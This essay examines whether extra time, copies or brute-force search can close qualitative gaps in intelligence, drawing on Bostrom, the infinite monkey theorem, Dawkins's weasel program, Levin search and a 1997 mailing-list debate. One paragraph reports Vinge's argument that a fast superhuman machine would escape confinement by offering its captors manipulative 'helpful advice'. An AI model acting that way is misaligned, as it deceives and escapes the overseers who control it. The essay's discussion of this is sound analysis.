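# Whether brute-force search or parallelism can close qualitative gaps in intelligence

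## What a qualitative gap is, and what more trials can do about it

Suppose one system solves a problem and another fails at it. The two might be a physicist and a student, a person and a dog, or a newer and an older computer program. Would a million copies of the weaker system, or a million years of its time, make up the difference? On one view, intelligence is basically trying things and keeping what works, so a weaker system with enough attempts will get wherever a stronger one gets. On the opposing view, some differences in ability are differences in kind, which more attempts can't remove. The usual proposals for closing such gaps are brute-force search, which means trying many candidates with little or no knowledge of which are promising, and parallelism, which means running many copies at once.

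In a standard example, ten thousand average physicists set out together to invent general relativity. According to AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, they would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment, and a sceptic can answer that the physicists might succeed if they had ten thousand years. Both sides are then relying on intuition. Getting further requires defining some terms and using a little probability.

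### Three forms of superintelligence

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes three ways a mind could far exceed a human mind.

A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. Bostrom's simplest example, which *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) quotes, is a whole brain emulation (a working copy of a brain in software) on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Such speeds seem physically possible. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire about a hundred times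 a second. Even if a machine needed a thousand consecutive switching operations to do the work of one neural spike, it would still run 10,000 times faster than a brain. This is an argument about what physics allows, not a claim about how many transistors it takes to simulate a neuron.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, an encyclopedia entry that follows Bostrom, the whole must vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. Existing companies and universities fall well short of this standard. A collective superintelligence improves when it gains members or its members organise themselves better.

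A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly better in how it thinks. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes it as able to do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all, though not necessarily better than humans at the work they can do. Bostrom compares this gap to the one between humans and other animals, and to the one between people who have a particular mental capacity and people who lack it. For instance, some people with otherwise normal minds cannot recognise or hum a simple tune, and an extra century of listening probably would not help them.

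A speed superintelligence amounts to an ordinary mind with extra time, and a collective superintelligence amounts to extra copies of ordinary minds. Everyone agrees that time and copies help with work that ordinary minds can already do. The dispute is over whether enough of either would let a system do what a quality superintelligence could do directly, without first building something more capable than itself.

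Extra speed and extra copies are not quite interchangeable either. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a single fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because a group has to divide the task and loses time to communication, and none of its members is any faster than before. A person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten ordinary people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. As a counterexample, the guide notes that groups often bring together people with different knowledge and approaches, though a single fast mind could in principle adopt those approaches one after another.

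Speed and headcount have units, so "ten times as fast" and "ten times as many" have clear meanings. According to the guide, there is no obvious way to multiply the quality of a mind by ten. A partial substitute is to pick a problem and measure how often a system's attempts succeed.

### Trials, hit rates and verifiers

Suppose we want to find the whole number x between 1 and 1,000 for which 7x + 3 = 2x + 1,888. The search space is the set of all candidates we could try, which here is the thousand whole numbers. A trial consists of picking a number, putting it into both sides of the equation and checking whether they agree. Whatever decides whether a candidate is correct is called a verifier, and it can be a line of arithmetic, a proof checker, a set of software tests or a human judge. The hit rate, p, is the probability that a single trial yields a correct solution.

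Someone who guesses at random has a hit rate of 1/1,000, because only 377 works. Someone who remembers school algebra subtracts 2x and 3 from both sides, divides by 5 and gets the answer on the first attempt, so their hit rate is close to 1. Both people face the same search space and use the same verifier, so the hit rate depends on the system as well as the problem. Much of what people call intelligence is the ability to raise it. This is possible only because the problem has a structure to exploit. If solutions were scattered through the search space without any pattern, a clever system would do no better on average than a stupid one. Guided search is search in which knowledge or feedback decides which candidates to try next. School algebra is an extreme case, in which knowledge leaves almost nothing to search.

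How long does the random guesser need? Assume that every trial has the same hit rate and that the trials are independent, so that the outcome of one has no bearing on the next. A single trial fails with probability 1 − p. All of n trials fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For an even chance, set (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 1/2 and take logarithms, which gives n = ln 2 / −ln(1 − p). When p is small, −ln(1 − p) is almost exactly p, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so

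n ≈ 0.69 / p.

With p = 1/1,000, the guesser needs 693 trials for an even chance of success and about 4,600 for a 99% chance. Failed guesses don't improve the odds, so a guesser who has failed 693 times still needs another 693 for an even chance. Crossing off the numbers already tried helps a little, reducing the trials needed for an even chance to 500 and guaranteeing success by the thousandth.

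Let p, the chance that a single trial succeeds, be 10⁻³⁰. An even chance of at least one success then takes about 7 × 10²⁹ trials. A computer that makes a billion trials a second would need 22 trillion years, about 1,600 times the age of the universe. A million such computers would need 22 million years. A trillion of them, or more than a hundred for every person alive, would need 22 years. Some conceivable hardware could therefore cope with a hit rate of 10⁻³⁰, but none could cope with 10⁻⁶⁰.

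The same arithmetic gives a first answer to the question about giving the weaker system a million copies and a million years. If each copy makes one trial a second, together they make about 3 × 10¹⁹ trials, enough for an even chance at any problem on which the system's hit rate is 2 × 10⁻²⁰ or better. On a problem with a hit rate of 10⁻³⁰, they would have about one chance in thirty billion of succeeding even once.

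The formula gives the same result whether trials run one after another or all at once, which is why copies look like a good substitute for time. But it holds only if the trials are independent. A million copies that start in the same state, with no source of randomness, will all make the same guess, so they amount to one trial.

### Two kinds of gap

In some cases the weaker system's chance of success on each trial is above zero but too small to be useful. Each further trial slightly raises the overall chance of success, which approaches certainty as the number of trials grows without limit. The only obstacle is that the system can't run enough trials to make success likely.

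In other cases, success has a ceiling that more trials cannot raise. A guesser who tries only even numbers will never guess 377, so p is exactly zero and 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ stays at zero for any n, even with a million copies guessing in parallel. A real system might be in this position because it cannot represent the solution, never generates the right sort of candidate, or has less memory than the solution needs. The verifier can also impose a ceiling, because one that accepts wrong candidates (false positives) will keep accepting them however many trials are run.

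These two situations are hard to tell apart from the outside. If a system has failed n times in a row, the highest hit rate compatible with that record at 95% confidence is about 3/n. A thousand straight failures therefore make a hit rate above 0.003 unlikely, but they don't help distinguish between one in a million, 10⁻³⁰ and zero. A record of failures never establishes a ceiling by itself; that also requires an argument about how the system generates its candidates. A single genuine success proves that the hit rate was above zero, though it may have been far too low to count on a second.

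### Possible in principle, and feasible

A qualitative gap is best understood as a difference in ability that remains when the weaker system gets any feasible amount of extra time, copies or attempts. This definition covers tasks the weaker system can never do, and also tasks where its chance of success per attempt is hopelessly small, such as 10⁻³⁰. Such a chance is still a quantity, but the computer scientist Aaronson (2011) argues in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that some quantitative gaps are so vast that one has to treat them as qualitative. He says this is usually true of the gaps of interest in complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. His examples are the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book, and between writing down a thousand-digit number and counting up to it.

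Aaronson discusses a problem that the logician Kurt Gödel raised in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, that of deciding whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most n symbols. A computer can decide this by checking whether any of the 2ⁿ strings of n binary symbols is a valid proof. With n = 1,000, Aaronson remarks, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the search is over. Adding more computers helps little, because each extra symbol doubles the number of strings. A million is roughly 2²⁰, so if one computer can check all proofs up to a certain length, a million computers can check proofs only about twenty symbols longer in the same time.

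A better method can do far more than that. Aaronson notes that trying every possible divisor of an n-digit number takes on the order of 2ⁿ steps, while the fastest known factoring method takes something like 2 raised to the cube root of n. The second estimate depends on plausible but unproved conjectures. Gödel pointed out that it would be hard to show that no such shortcut exists for finding proofs. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that no shortcut works in general, but nobody has proved it. A claim that only brute force would work therefore often reflects the methods people currently know.

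The same distinction arises in arguments about the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) calls the test trivial in principle, because one could write a lookup table with a reply to everything an examiner might say. But even for short conversations, the table would take up more space than the observable universe. *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) gives a simpler example, a child who has memorized the multiplication tables and looks up each product in her mind. Her table for single digits has about a hundred entries. For three-digit numbers it would need about a million, and each further digit would multiply the size by another hundred. People hold conversations with brains of ordinary size, and the 2015 paper concludes that the mind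 does not work by consulting a table.

There is also a more ambitious argument that no gap in intelligence is qualitative. A person with a pencil, enough paper and enough patience can carry out the steps of any computer program. If a superior mind is a program, then a person could in principle work through its every thought by hand, and its superiority would come down to speed. I think this argument is sound in principle, but the person would need enough time to carry out the steps, and they would need to have the program already, which they may be unable to find.

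Ordinary speech makes different hit rates easy to confuse. "It would get there eventually" is true of any rate above zero, whether 1/1,000 or 10⁻³⁰, but people also say "it would never get there" about a rate of 10⁻³⁰, as they do about zero. Two people can therefore agree on every number in a case and still disagree about whether the search would get there.

### Three questions

To judge whether more trials would close a particular gap, one must first know whether the weaker system can produce a solution at all and, if so, how often. An estimate of this hit rate to the nearest power of ten is usually enough.

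A million answers that include one correct answer are useless to a person who cannot pick it out. Many problems, such as Sudoku, have solutions that are much easier to recognise than to find, and brute force has its best chance on these. For other problems, such as judging whether a new theory in physics is right, checking an answer may require the very ability that the weaker system lacks.

How much extra copies help also depends on whether the work can be split up. Independent guesses can be divided perfectly among copies. But a task in which each step needs the result of the one before has what computer scientists call serial depth, and extra copies cannot shorten that sequence of steps. AISafety.info gives the example of writing an operating system, which no number of people could do in one minute.

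Easy checking and splitting do not make up for a low hit rate. In Gödel's search for proofs, a simple program can recognise a valid proof without error, and any number of machines can share the work, but searching for a proof a thousand symbols long is still hopeless.

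## Monkeys at typewriters, with and without feedback

According to the infinite monkey theorem, a monkey that strikes typewriter keys at random forever will, with probability 1, type any given text, including the complete works of Shakespeare. The monkey's typing is pure brute-force search, and people often cite the theorem to show that blind trial and error can produce anything.

The proof uses the formula for repeated trials. Suppose the typewriter has K keys and the text has L characters, and each keystroke is equally likely to land on any key, whatever came before. Divide the monkey's output into blocks of L characters. Each block independently matches the text with probability p = 1/Kᴸ, which is tiny but above zero. The chance that the first n blocks all fail is therefore (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

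The theorem treats the monkey as a random-number generator and assumes that the typewriter has every character in the target text. If the typewriter has no letter E, the chance of producing *Hamlet* is zero. Real monkeys don't type at random. When a Plymouth University project left a keyboard with six macaques for about a month, they produced five pages, mostly of the letter S.

### What monkeys could type in a finite universe

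The French mathematician Émile Borel (1913), in *La mécanique statique et l'irréversibilité*, imagined a million monkeys typing ten hours a day and producing, within a year, exact copies of the books in the world's richest libraries. He meant this as an example of something extraordinarily unlikely, and argued that even a brief violation of the laws of statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the random motion of molecules, was less likely still. At one keystroke a second on a 30-key typewriter, his monkeys would have had about an even chance of typing one particular string of nine characters in that year. Kontoyiannis (2025), in *Shakespeare, Entropy and Educated Monkeys*, quotes Borel's passage in a shortened form that reads like a prediction.

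Woodcock and Falletta (2024), in *A numerical evaluation of the Finite Monkeys Theorem*, calculated what the world's chimpanzees could type before the heat death of the universe, which they placed 10¹⁰⁰ years from now. They assumed a constant population of about 200,000, with each chimpanzee pressing one key a second around the clock on a 30-key typewriter for a working life of a billion seconds. A single chimpanzee would have about a 5% chance of typing "bananas" in its lifetime. "I chimp, therefore I am" takes about 10³⁴ keystrokes on average, so the chimpanzees alive today would almost certainly not type it, but their successors would. The chance of typing the complete works of Shakespeare before the heat death is about 6 × 10^−7,448,254.

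The chimpanzees would make about 6 × 10¹¹² keystrokes in all. That is enough to expect a particular string of about 76 characters, or roughly one line of print, to appear.

Adding monkeys helps as little as adding computers does in Gödel's search for proofs. Woodcock and Falletta show that M monkeys working independently cut the expected wait for a text of L characters, typed on K keys, from Kᴸ keystrokes to Kᴸ/M. Going from one chimpanzee to 200,000 therefore adds fewer than four characters to the text they can expect to type in the same time. In a comment that Smithsonian Magazine repeats, Woodcock accepts that the theorem is true but says it has "no relevance to our own universe".

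Physics limits how much computation even the best possible hardware could do. In *Computational capacity of the universe*, Lloyd (2001) starts from a theorem in quantum mechanics that limits how fast any physical system can change from one state to another. A system with energy E above its lowest possible level can perform at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter in the observable universe and finds that it can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on about 10⁹⁰ bits of memory, excluding gravity.

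Even if each of those operations had been a complete attempt at a text, the universe could by now have gone through only the strings of up to 83 characters, using 26 letters and a space. The operation count is a rough estimate, but raising it a thousandfold would add only about two characters to that limit.

*Hamlet* has about 160,000 characters without punctuation. Kontoyiannis calculates that a monkey typing randomly at an average person's speed would need 10^232,784 years to produce it. Using the entire universe as a computer would reduce that exponent by only about 120.

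### A monkey that knows English

Kontoyiannis also considers an "educated monkey", which still types at random but produces only statistically typical English. He estimates how much this helps using the entropy rate of English, h, which is the average number of bits of information per character. The educated monkey has to search only the typical texts of length L, of which there are about 2ᴸʰ, all roughly equally likely.

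A character chosen at random from 27 symbols carries about 4.75 bits. Kontoyiannis takes the entropy of English, h, to be 0.863 bits per character, which is lower because the preceding text makes the next character easier to predict. Each additional character therefore multiplies the search time by 27 for the random monkey and by about 1.8 for the educated one. The random monkey needs 4.2 × 10¹⁷ years to type "To be or not to be", and the educated one needs about three hours. For a longer line in *The Merry Wives of Windsor*, "Better three hours too soon than a minute too late", the times are 2.7 × 10⁶³ years and 73,000 years.

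The times for short phrases depend heavily on the estimate of h. If h is 1.13, a value Kontoyiannis also lists among the most reliable, the line from *The Merry Wives* would take about 750 million years. The formula is also an approximation for long texts, and a particular short phrase may be much more or less predictable than average English.

The educated monkey would need 10^42,277 years to type *Hamlet*. Knowing English cuts the exponent by more than 80%, but the task is still hopeless because the monkey has to get the entire play right in a single attempt. A language model sampled thousands of times is roughly this kind of educated monkey, though many of the questions people give it have short answers or more than one acceptable answer.

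### Keeping partial successes

In *The Blind Watchmaker*, Richard Dawkins (1986) gave the monkey an easier target, the line METHINKS IT IS LIKE A WEASEL from *Hamlet*. The line has 28 characters, counting spaces, and each can be any of 26 letters or a space, so there are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, possible strings. Dawkins estimated that his computer would take about 10³⁰ years to find the line by typing 28 random characters at a time.

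He then changed the program so that it still began with a random string but made many copies of it, with a small chance of copying errors. It compared every copy with the target line and kept the one that resembled it most, however slight the resemblance. That copy became the parent of the next generation. The first run had reached METHINGS IT ISWLIKE B WECSEL after 30 generations and hit the target in generation 43. Two further runs took 64 and 41 generations. The first run took about half an hour, and when Dawkins rewrote the program in a faster programming language, it took 11 seconds.

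Each generation involves many trials, because the program examines many copies. With a hundred copies per generation, for example, 43 generations would still total only 4,300 strings.

Dawkins calls this cumulative selection, and he calls the original method, in which every attempt starts afresh, single-step selection. To see why they differ so much, suppose a task has n steps and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability p. If the verifier checks only the finished product, all n steps must be right in the same trial. This has probability pⁿ, so it takes 1/pⁿ trials on average. If the verifier instead checks each step and the searcher keeps the correct ones, each step takes 1/p attempts on average, and all n steps take n/p.

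For the weasel line, p is 1/27 and n is 28. Checking only the whole line requires about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰ attempts at it, while checking each letter requires 28 × 27 = 756 keystrokes. A 29th character would multiply the number of attempts by 27 and add 27 to the number of keystrokes.

Wilf and Ewens (2010), in *There's plenty of time for evolution*, analyse a version in which the searcher guesses every letter at once, learns which guesses are right, keeps those and guesses again at the rest. (The program in *The Blind Watchmaker* is a little looser. It doesn't lock correct letters in place, but a copy that loses one will usually lose out to a better copy.) In each round, about one in K of the remaining wrong letters comes right, so the number still wrong falls by a roughly constant fraction. The average number of rounds is close to

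(ln L + 0.577) / ln(K/(K − 1)) + 1/2,

which gives 104 rounds for the weasel line. Because the length enters only through its logarithm, very long texts are not much harder. In their own example, a text of 20,000 letters from a 40-letter alphabet takes about 390 rounds by a simplified formula, or 414 by the full one. The number of possible texts is 40^20,000, or about 10^32,041. (The paper prints 10^34,040, which appears to be a slip.)

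Feedback on each letter also makes extra typists far more useful. A single typist working through the weasel line one letter at a time needs 756 keystrokes on average. With 28 typists, one for each position, the wait falls to 104 keystrokes. With 756 typists, one for each key at each position, one keystroke each is enough. If the verifier checks only the whole line, 756 typists reduce the wait from about 10⁴⁰ attempts to about 10³⁷.

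The feedback doesn't have to be this detailed. Suppose the verifier checks one word at a time, with the spaces already filled in. The longest word, METHINKS, takes about 280 billion (27⁸) attempts on average, and the other words add very little. A computer that makes a billion attempts a second would finish in about five minutes. The number of attempts depends mostly on the longest stretch that the searcher has to get right before receiving any feedback.

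### The target in the program

An obvious objection is that the weasel program already contains the answer. *The Weasel Program*, an article in the Christian magazine *Salvo*, argues that a designer programmed the simulation to aim for a specific distant goal, while Darwinian evolution has no foresight. It adds that natural selection tends to eliminate offspring that don't function. Most of the strings the program breeds from are gibberish, and a half-correct sentence is usually useless.

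Dawkins had already conceded the first point in the same chapter. He calls the model "misleading in important ways", because life has no distant target and selection always works by a short-term criterion, such as survival or reproduction. He offers the program only to illustrate the difference between single-step and cumulative selection.

Dawkins then describes a second program, which has no stored target. It draws branching figures, which he calls biomorphs, by a rule that depends on nine numbers, or "genes". Each child differs from its parent by one unit in one gene, so a parent has 18 possible children. A person picks which child to breed from, so Dawkins accepts that this is artificial selection rather than natural selection.

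The objection is correct that the weasel program can't discover anything, because a program that scores strings by comparing them with a stored sentence can only return that sentence. But the derivation of p⁻ⁿ and n/p doesn't depend on where the score comes from. A walker in thick fog can climb a hill without knowing where the summit is, by always stepping upwards. The walker might get stuck on a lower peak, but the slope is still useful information.

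The point about function is harder to answer, because cumulative selection needs partial solutions that score better than no solution. If a string scored zero until all 28 letters were right, the program would have no basis for selecting one copy over another, and the search would again take about 10⁴⁰ trials. The weasel program assumes that every correct letter raises the score, and the model of Wilf and Ewens similarly assumes that selection can keep an improvement at one gene regardless of the others. A program about sentences cannot show whether such a series of small improvements exists in living things, which is a question about biology.

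### A library of every text

Given unlimited time, the monkeys would produce every possible text. The writer Jorge Luis Borges imagined such a collection in a 1939 essay, "The Total Library". It would include a proof of Fermat's last theorem and a complete catalogue of the library, but also a purported proof that the catalogue was wrong. Finding the right book would require a way to tell true texts from false ones, so having the library would not amount to having all knowledge.

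But finding the right text takes as much information as writing it. The number of bits needed to pick out one possibility is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. A library of all 28-character texts has 27²⁸ items, so picking one takes log₂(27²⁸), or about 133 bits. Writing a 28-character text means choosing one of 27 symbols 28 times, which also takes about 133 bits. If the library shelves its texts alphabetically, a visitor looking for the weasel line goes to the M section, then the ME shelves, then MET, and has spelled out the whole line by the time they reach it.

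A cleverer catalogue could give some texts shorter shelf numbers, but only by giving others longer ones. If it favoured typical English, the shelf number for *Hamlet* would shrink from about 770,000 bits to about 140,000, based on Kontoyiannis's entropy estimate. Building such a catalogue requires a great deal of knowledge about English, and somebody would still have to supply the 140,000 bits that distinguish *Hamlet* from other texts of the same length.

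A visitor without a shelf number could read books at random until they recognised a masterpiece, but their hit rate would be the same as the monkeys', and they would also need a very good verifier. More than four million books in the library differ from *Hamlet* by exactly one character, and a reader who had never seen the play could not reliably tell which version was Shakespeare's. They could check every letter against a copy of the play, but if they had a copy, they would not need to search the library.

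The infinite monkey theorem proves that a random typist has a nonzero chance of producing any given text, so success is certain in the limit. It doesn't address whether a search with feedback is feasible. Wilf and Ewens wrote their paper to rebut the argument that evolution had too little time because it would need about Kᴸ trials. That figure applies only to a search that starts over after every failure, not to one that keeps its partial successes. People who cite the monkeys to show that enough copies of a weak system can match a strong one make the opposite mistake, because even one short sentence can take 10⁴⁰ random attempts, which is more than anyone can make.

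## A dog given a thousand years to think

A well-known thought experiment about speed concerns a dog. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) argued that people could not safely confine a machine much cleverer than themselves. He asked readers to imagine being locked in their homes by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He expected that, within a few years of their own time, the prisoners would think of some "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free.

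Vinge called a mind that is human in kind but very fast weakly superhuman. He thought strong superhumanity would take more than speed. To illustrate the difference, he imagined a dog's mind running very fast and asked, "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?" At a million times normal speed, the thousand years would take less than nine hours. Vinge gave no argument for answering no, but he added that a dog's mind might do better if somebody cleverly rewired it before speeding it up.

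The world has at least half a billion dogs, which together live through a thousand years about every minute without producing a human insight. But this is evidence only about adding more dogs, since each one starts from scratch and dies within twenty years. A single dog that lived for a thousand years could build on what it learned in its first century. It would be certain never to reach a human insight only if a dog's learning levels off. It probably does, since dogs have no language in which to record an idea or combine it with another. Old dogs know more than young ones, but they don't seem to be any closer to learning arithmetic.

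### Twenty poodles and a Turing machine

In October 1997, Nick Bostrom put a similar question to the Extropians, an email list for people interested in radical future technology. In *Genius dogs* (Bostrom, 1997), he asked whether speeding up a human brain enough would make it a superintelligence, and whether it would do the same for a dog's brain.

Bostrom thought both could, and his argument used the Turing machine, a very simple imaginary computer. It reads one symbol on a tape, looks up what to do in a fixed table, writes a symbol, moves one place along the tape and repeats. A universal Turing machine can run any program written on its tape, and so can a patient person with enough scrap paper. He assumed that everything a brain or a finite superintelligence does is computable, so a person who ran the right program fast enough would produce everything the superintelligence produces.

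In his recipe for dogs, a trainer spends a few months teaching twenty poodles to push with a paw in response to coloured lights, which is enough to carry out the basic operations of a Turing machine. Someone then uploads their brains to a "Jupiter brain", a hypothetical computer the size of a planet. The instructions are on the tape, so the dogs don't have to remember them. The dogs get bored and make mistakes, but not all at once, so the majority's choice becomes the output, and any dog that disagrees gets a virtual electric shock. The program on the tape could simulate the brain of a human genius.

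Adding poodles in this scheme makes the pack better at following instructions, but no better at writing them. Suppose each poodle makes a mistake on one step in twenty, independently of the others. At least half of a pack of twenty would make a mistake on the same step only about once in 90 million steps. For at least half of a pack of a hundred, it would happen about once in 10³⁷ steps.

Speed matters as well. If one second of a genius's thought takes 10¹⁵ elementary steps, a pack of dogs that completes one step a second would need about 32 million years to reproduce that second.

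The replies, titled *Re: Genius dogs*, began within an hour. Yudkowsky (1997), a writer on AI, told Bostrom he was making much the same mistake as the philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book. The man understands none of the Chinese, and Searle concluded that running a program cannot by itself produce understanding. Yudkowsky argued that the intelligence belongs to the program, whether a human, a dog, a robot or a computer carries out the steps. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg (1997) compared the dogs to neurons, which are not intelligent either. Bostrom called his own message "rather silly" and agreed that only the whole system would be superintelligent.

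The programmer Hal Finney (1997) raised the more damaging objection that Bostrom's argument assumes a superintelligent program already exists. Anyone who had such a program would run it on a computer rather than on poodles. Finney wrote that the interesting question is how difficult it would be to create the program. The Turing-machine argument shows that slow and stupid parts can run any program, but somebody still has to supply or find the program.

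### An average person with unlimited time

Sandberg distinguished qualitative intelligence, the ability to come up with good solutions, from quantitative intelligence, the ability to solve many problems in a given period. He argued that speeding up a mind increases only the quantitative kind, so an uploaded dog would remain a dog even if it lived for millennia.

Extra time can improve the quality of a mind's solutions as well as increase their number, provided that its chance of success on each attempt isn't too small and it can recognise success. With 700 trials, someone guessing equations at random may well find the same answer as somebody who knows algebra. Sandberg's uploaded dog would keep thinking at a dog's level only if its abilities have a ceiling, which is plausible for dogs but much less obvious for people.

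Finney argued that an average person would also never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, however long and hard they worked. To test this, he proposed giving an average person unlimited time to solve hard problems from the exams of Mensa, a society for people with high IQ scores. He worried that it might be hard to prevent cheating.

Nobody in the thread ran the test, and its results would be hard to interpret. Suppose the person solves eight of twenty puzzles in the first hour and only one more in the next hundred hours. This would suggest a ceiling, but we couldn't tell whether the chance of solving the rest was very low or zero. The person may also lack a verifier, because someone who can't see the pattern in a puzzle often can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Even a perfect score would be weak evidence about discovering general relativity. A puzzle's solver knows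 that its author has already found a short answer, while Einstein worked on a problem nobody had solved, without knowing that a short answer existed.

Another member of the list, Damien Sullivan (1997), agreed that a dog's hardware would keep it from discovering relativity, but thought that a normal human, or one not far above average, might do it. He blamed poor education for much of the apparent gap between people. His parents had fought for him to take algebra in fifth grade, and by eighth grade he was learning calculus, when even "gifted" pupils were lucky to take algebra. This is some evidence that schools teach many children less than they could learn. But Finney was asking about discovery, and Sullivan learned calculus from people who already knew it.

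### Searching for the program

Bostrom then offered a bolder hypothesis. He suggested that less than a week of teaching would enable a person of normal intelligence who knows basic programming to program a superintelligence, given an arbitrarily powerful computer with cameras, microphones and robot arms. He thought a "universal intelligence algorithm" might fit on the back of an envelope, and that a clever person might discover one in a few months or even an afternoon. Nobody had done so because the algorithm would be too inefficient to be useful in practice.

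Finney had asked the list a similar question a year earlier: if a genie gave you a computer with infinite speed and memory, what program would you write first, and what would you expect to learn from it? The few people who replied thought they might need only days to produce an intelligent program. When Finney tried to think of an actual plan, he found it hard to know where to start.

In 1973, the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a systematic way to start. Levin search, which Hutter (2002) explains in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a large number, where a single multiplication shows whether a proposed answer is right. The search runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs. A program l bits long gets a fraction 2⁻ˡ of the computer's time, so each extra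 bit halves its share. The search stops when an output passes the check.

Infinitely many programs can share one computer in this way. In a simpler version that Hutter also describes, program 1 runs on every second step, program 2 runs on every second step that remains, and so on. The order therefore begins 1, 2, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 4.

Now suppose that some program of l bits would solve the problem in time t, including the time to check its answer. It gets 2⁻ˡ of the computer's time, so Levin search will have the answer after at most

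2ˡ × t.

If t is one second and the program is 20 bits long, the search takes at most 12 days. At 40 bits the limit is 35,000 years. At 100 bits, the length of about twelve characters of ordinary computer text, the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰ and the limit is 4 × 10²² years.

The factor depends only on the length of the program, so it stays the same however large the problem becomes. As the numbers to be factored get longer, the upper bound on Levin search's running time grows only in proportion to the running time of the best factoring program, even if nobody knows what that program is. Computer scientists call such a method optimal up to a constant factor. The bound holds for every program that solves the problem, so a longer program can give a tighter bound if it is fast enough. A program ten bits longer does so if it is more than about a thousand times faster.

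But the constant is enormous for any program of interest. Lloyd estimates that the whole universe has performed 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, and that many would guarantee success only for programs of up to about 400 bits, or fifty characters. A programming language with well-chosen commands could fit far more into fifty characters, but its designer would then have supplied part of the solution.

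Like a well-designed language, previous discoveries can speed up the search. In *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a version of Levin search that reuses its solutions to earlier problems. In his experiments, this made the search 1,000 times faster, which is equivalent to shortening the program by about ten bits. In *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, Trevisan (2010) investigates whether a better method could make the running time grow as a fixed power of the program's length instead of exponentially.

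Levin search also needs a verifier, and the people on the Extropians list could not think of one for intelligence. Sandberg wrote, "It seems to take AI to recognize AI." Bostrom accepted that an exhaustive search would need a formal criterion of success, because a person could not judge every candidate by hand. A fixed IQ test wouldn't work, since the search would find a program that answered those questions and could do nothing else.

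Finney imagined using his infinitely fast computer to run Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete. He expected it to produce zillions of tangled programs that would take years to study. There might be human-level intelligences among them, communicating in fragments of code, and an observer might not be able to tell where one ended and the next began.

Hutter's algorithm relaxes the need for a quick check by searching for programs together with mathematical proofs that they do what the user specified. On large problems, it takes at most about five times as long as the fastest program whose correctness and speed it can prove. But it also needs a fixed start-up time, which grows exponentially with the length of the proof and which Hutter calls "tremendous". The user must also specify the problem exactly. Hutter writes that the result "does not help at all" with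 poorly specified problems, and "write an intelligent program" is a very poorly specified problem.

One way to specify it is to reward an agent for doing well in an environment it doesn't know. Hutter mentions an agent he designed that outperforms every other agent limited to time t and space l, but requires around t × 2ˡ computation. If l is 1,000 bits, the factor 2ˡ is about 10³⁰¹. This looks much like the algorithm Bostrom had guessed at, simple enough to write down and far too inefficient to run. It also partly answers Finney, because someone with an infinitely fast computer would at least know what to try. On any computer that could exist, a blind search through programs is hopeless unless the one it needs to find is very short. Natural selection did find a design for human brains, but it could keep partial successes, which basic Levin search does not.

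### Direct and indirect reach

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which is what it can do by first building something more capable. A very fast mind, a very large group of minds and a qualitatively better mind could each eventually build the other two, so all three have the same indirect reach, as *Superintelligence 5* summarises the argument. Bostrom puts present-day humans in the same class, assuming they will eventually create some kind of superintelligence. Dogs presumably don't belong there, because a dog could not build a better mind however long it lived.

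Speed helps most with tasks that require a long sequence of steps, and adding more minds helps most with tasks that divide into parts. Bostrom thinks a qualitatively better mind could also solve some problems that are, for practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of faster minds or larger groups. He is more confident that a loose collection of ordinary minds would fail at these problems than that a single very fast mind would. For example, he doubts that an office building full of hack writers could produce the equal of Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*.

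He expects such problems to have many interdependent parts and no steps that anyone can check separately. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p, solving such a problem takes 1/pⁿ attempts, compared with n/p if each step could be checked separately. He adds that these problems might require concepts too deep or complicated for humans to discover or use.

Direct and indirect reach are hard to tell apart, which is a problem for this position. Humans have greatly extended what they can think about by inventing written numerals, algebra and calculus, without building a better mind. A very fast human could spend thousands of subjective years inventing more such tools. If what that human then achieved counted as direct reach, there might be few or no problems left that only a better mind could solve. Bostrom concedes that nobody can clearly see what these problems are. His best reply is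 that humans might be unable to grasp some ideas even after someone else had found them. People can hold only about four or five items in working memory at once, and notation may not always make up for that.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, denies that any such ideas exist. He calls humans universal explainers, which can in principle understand anything that any mind can. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he argues that a brain, like a universal Turing machine, can run any program given enough time and memory, so the only hardware limits on human thought are speed and memory. If someone built a computer that thought faster than a brain, people could use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

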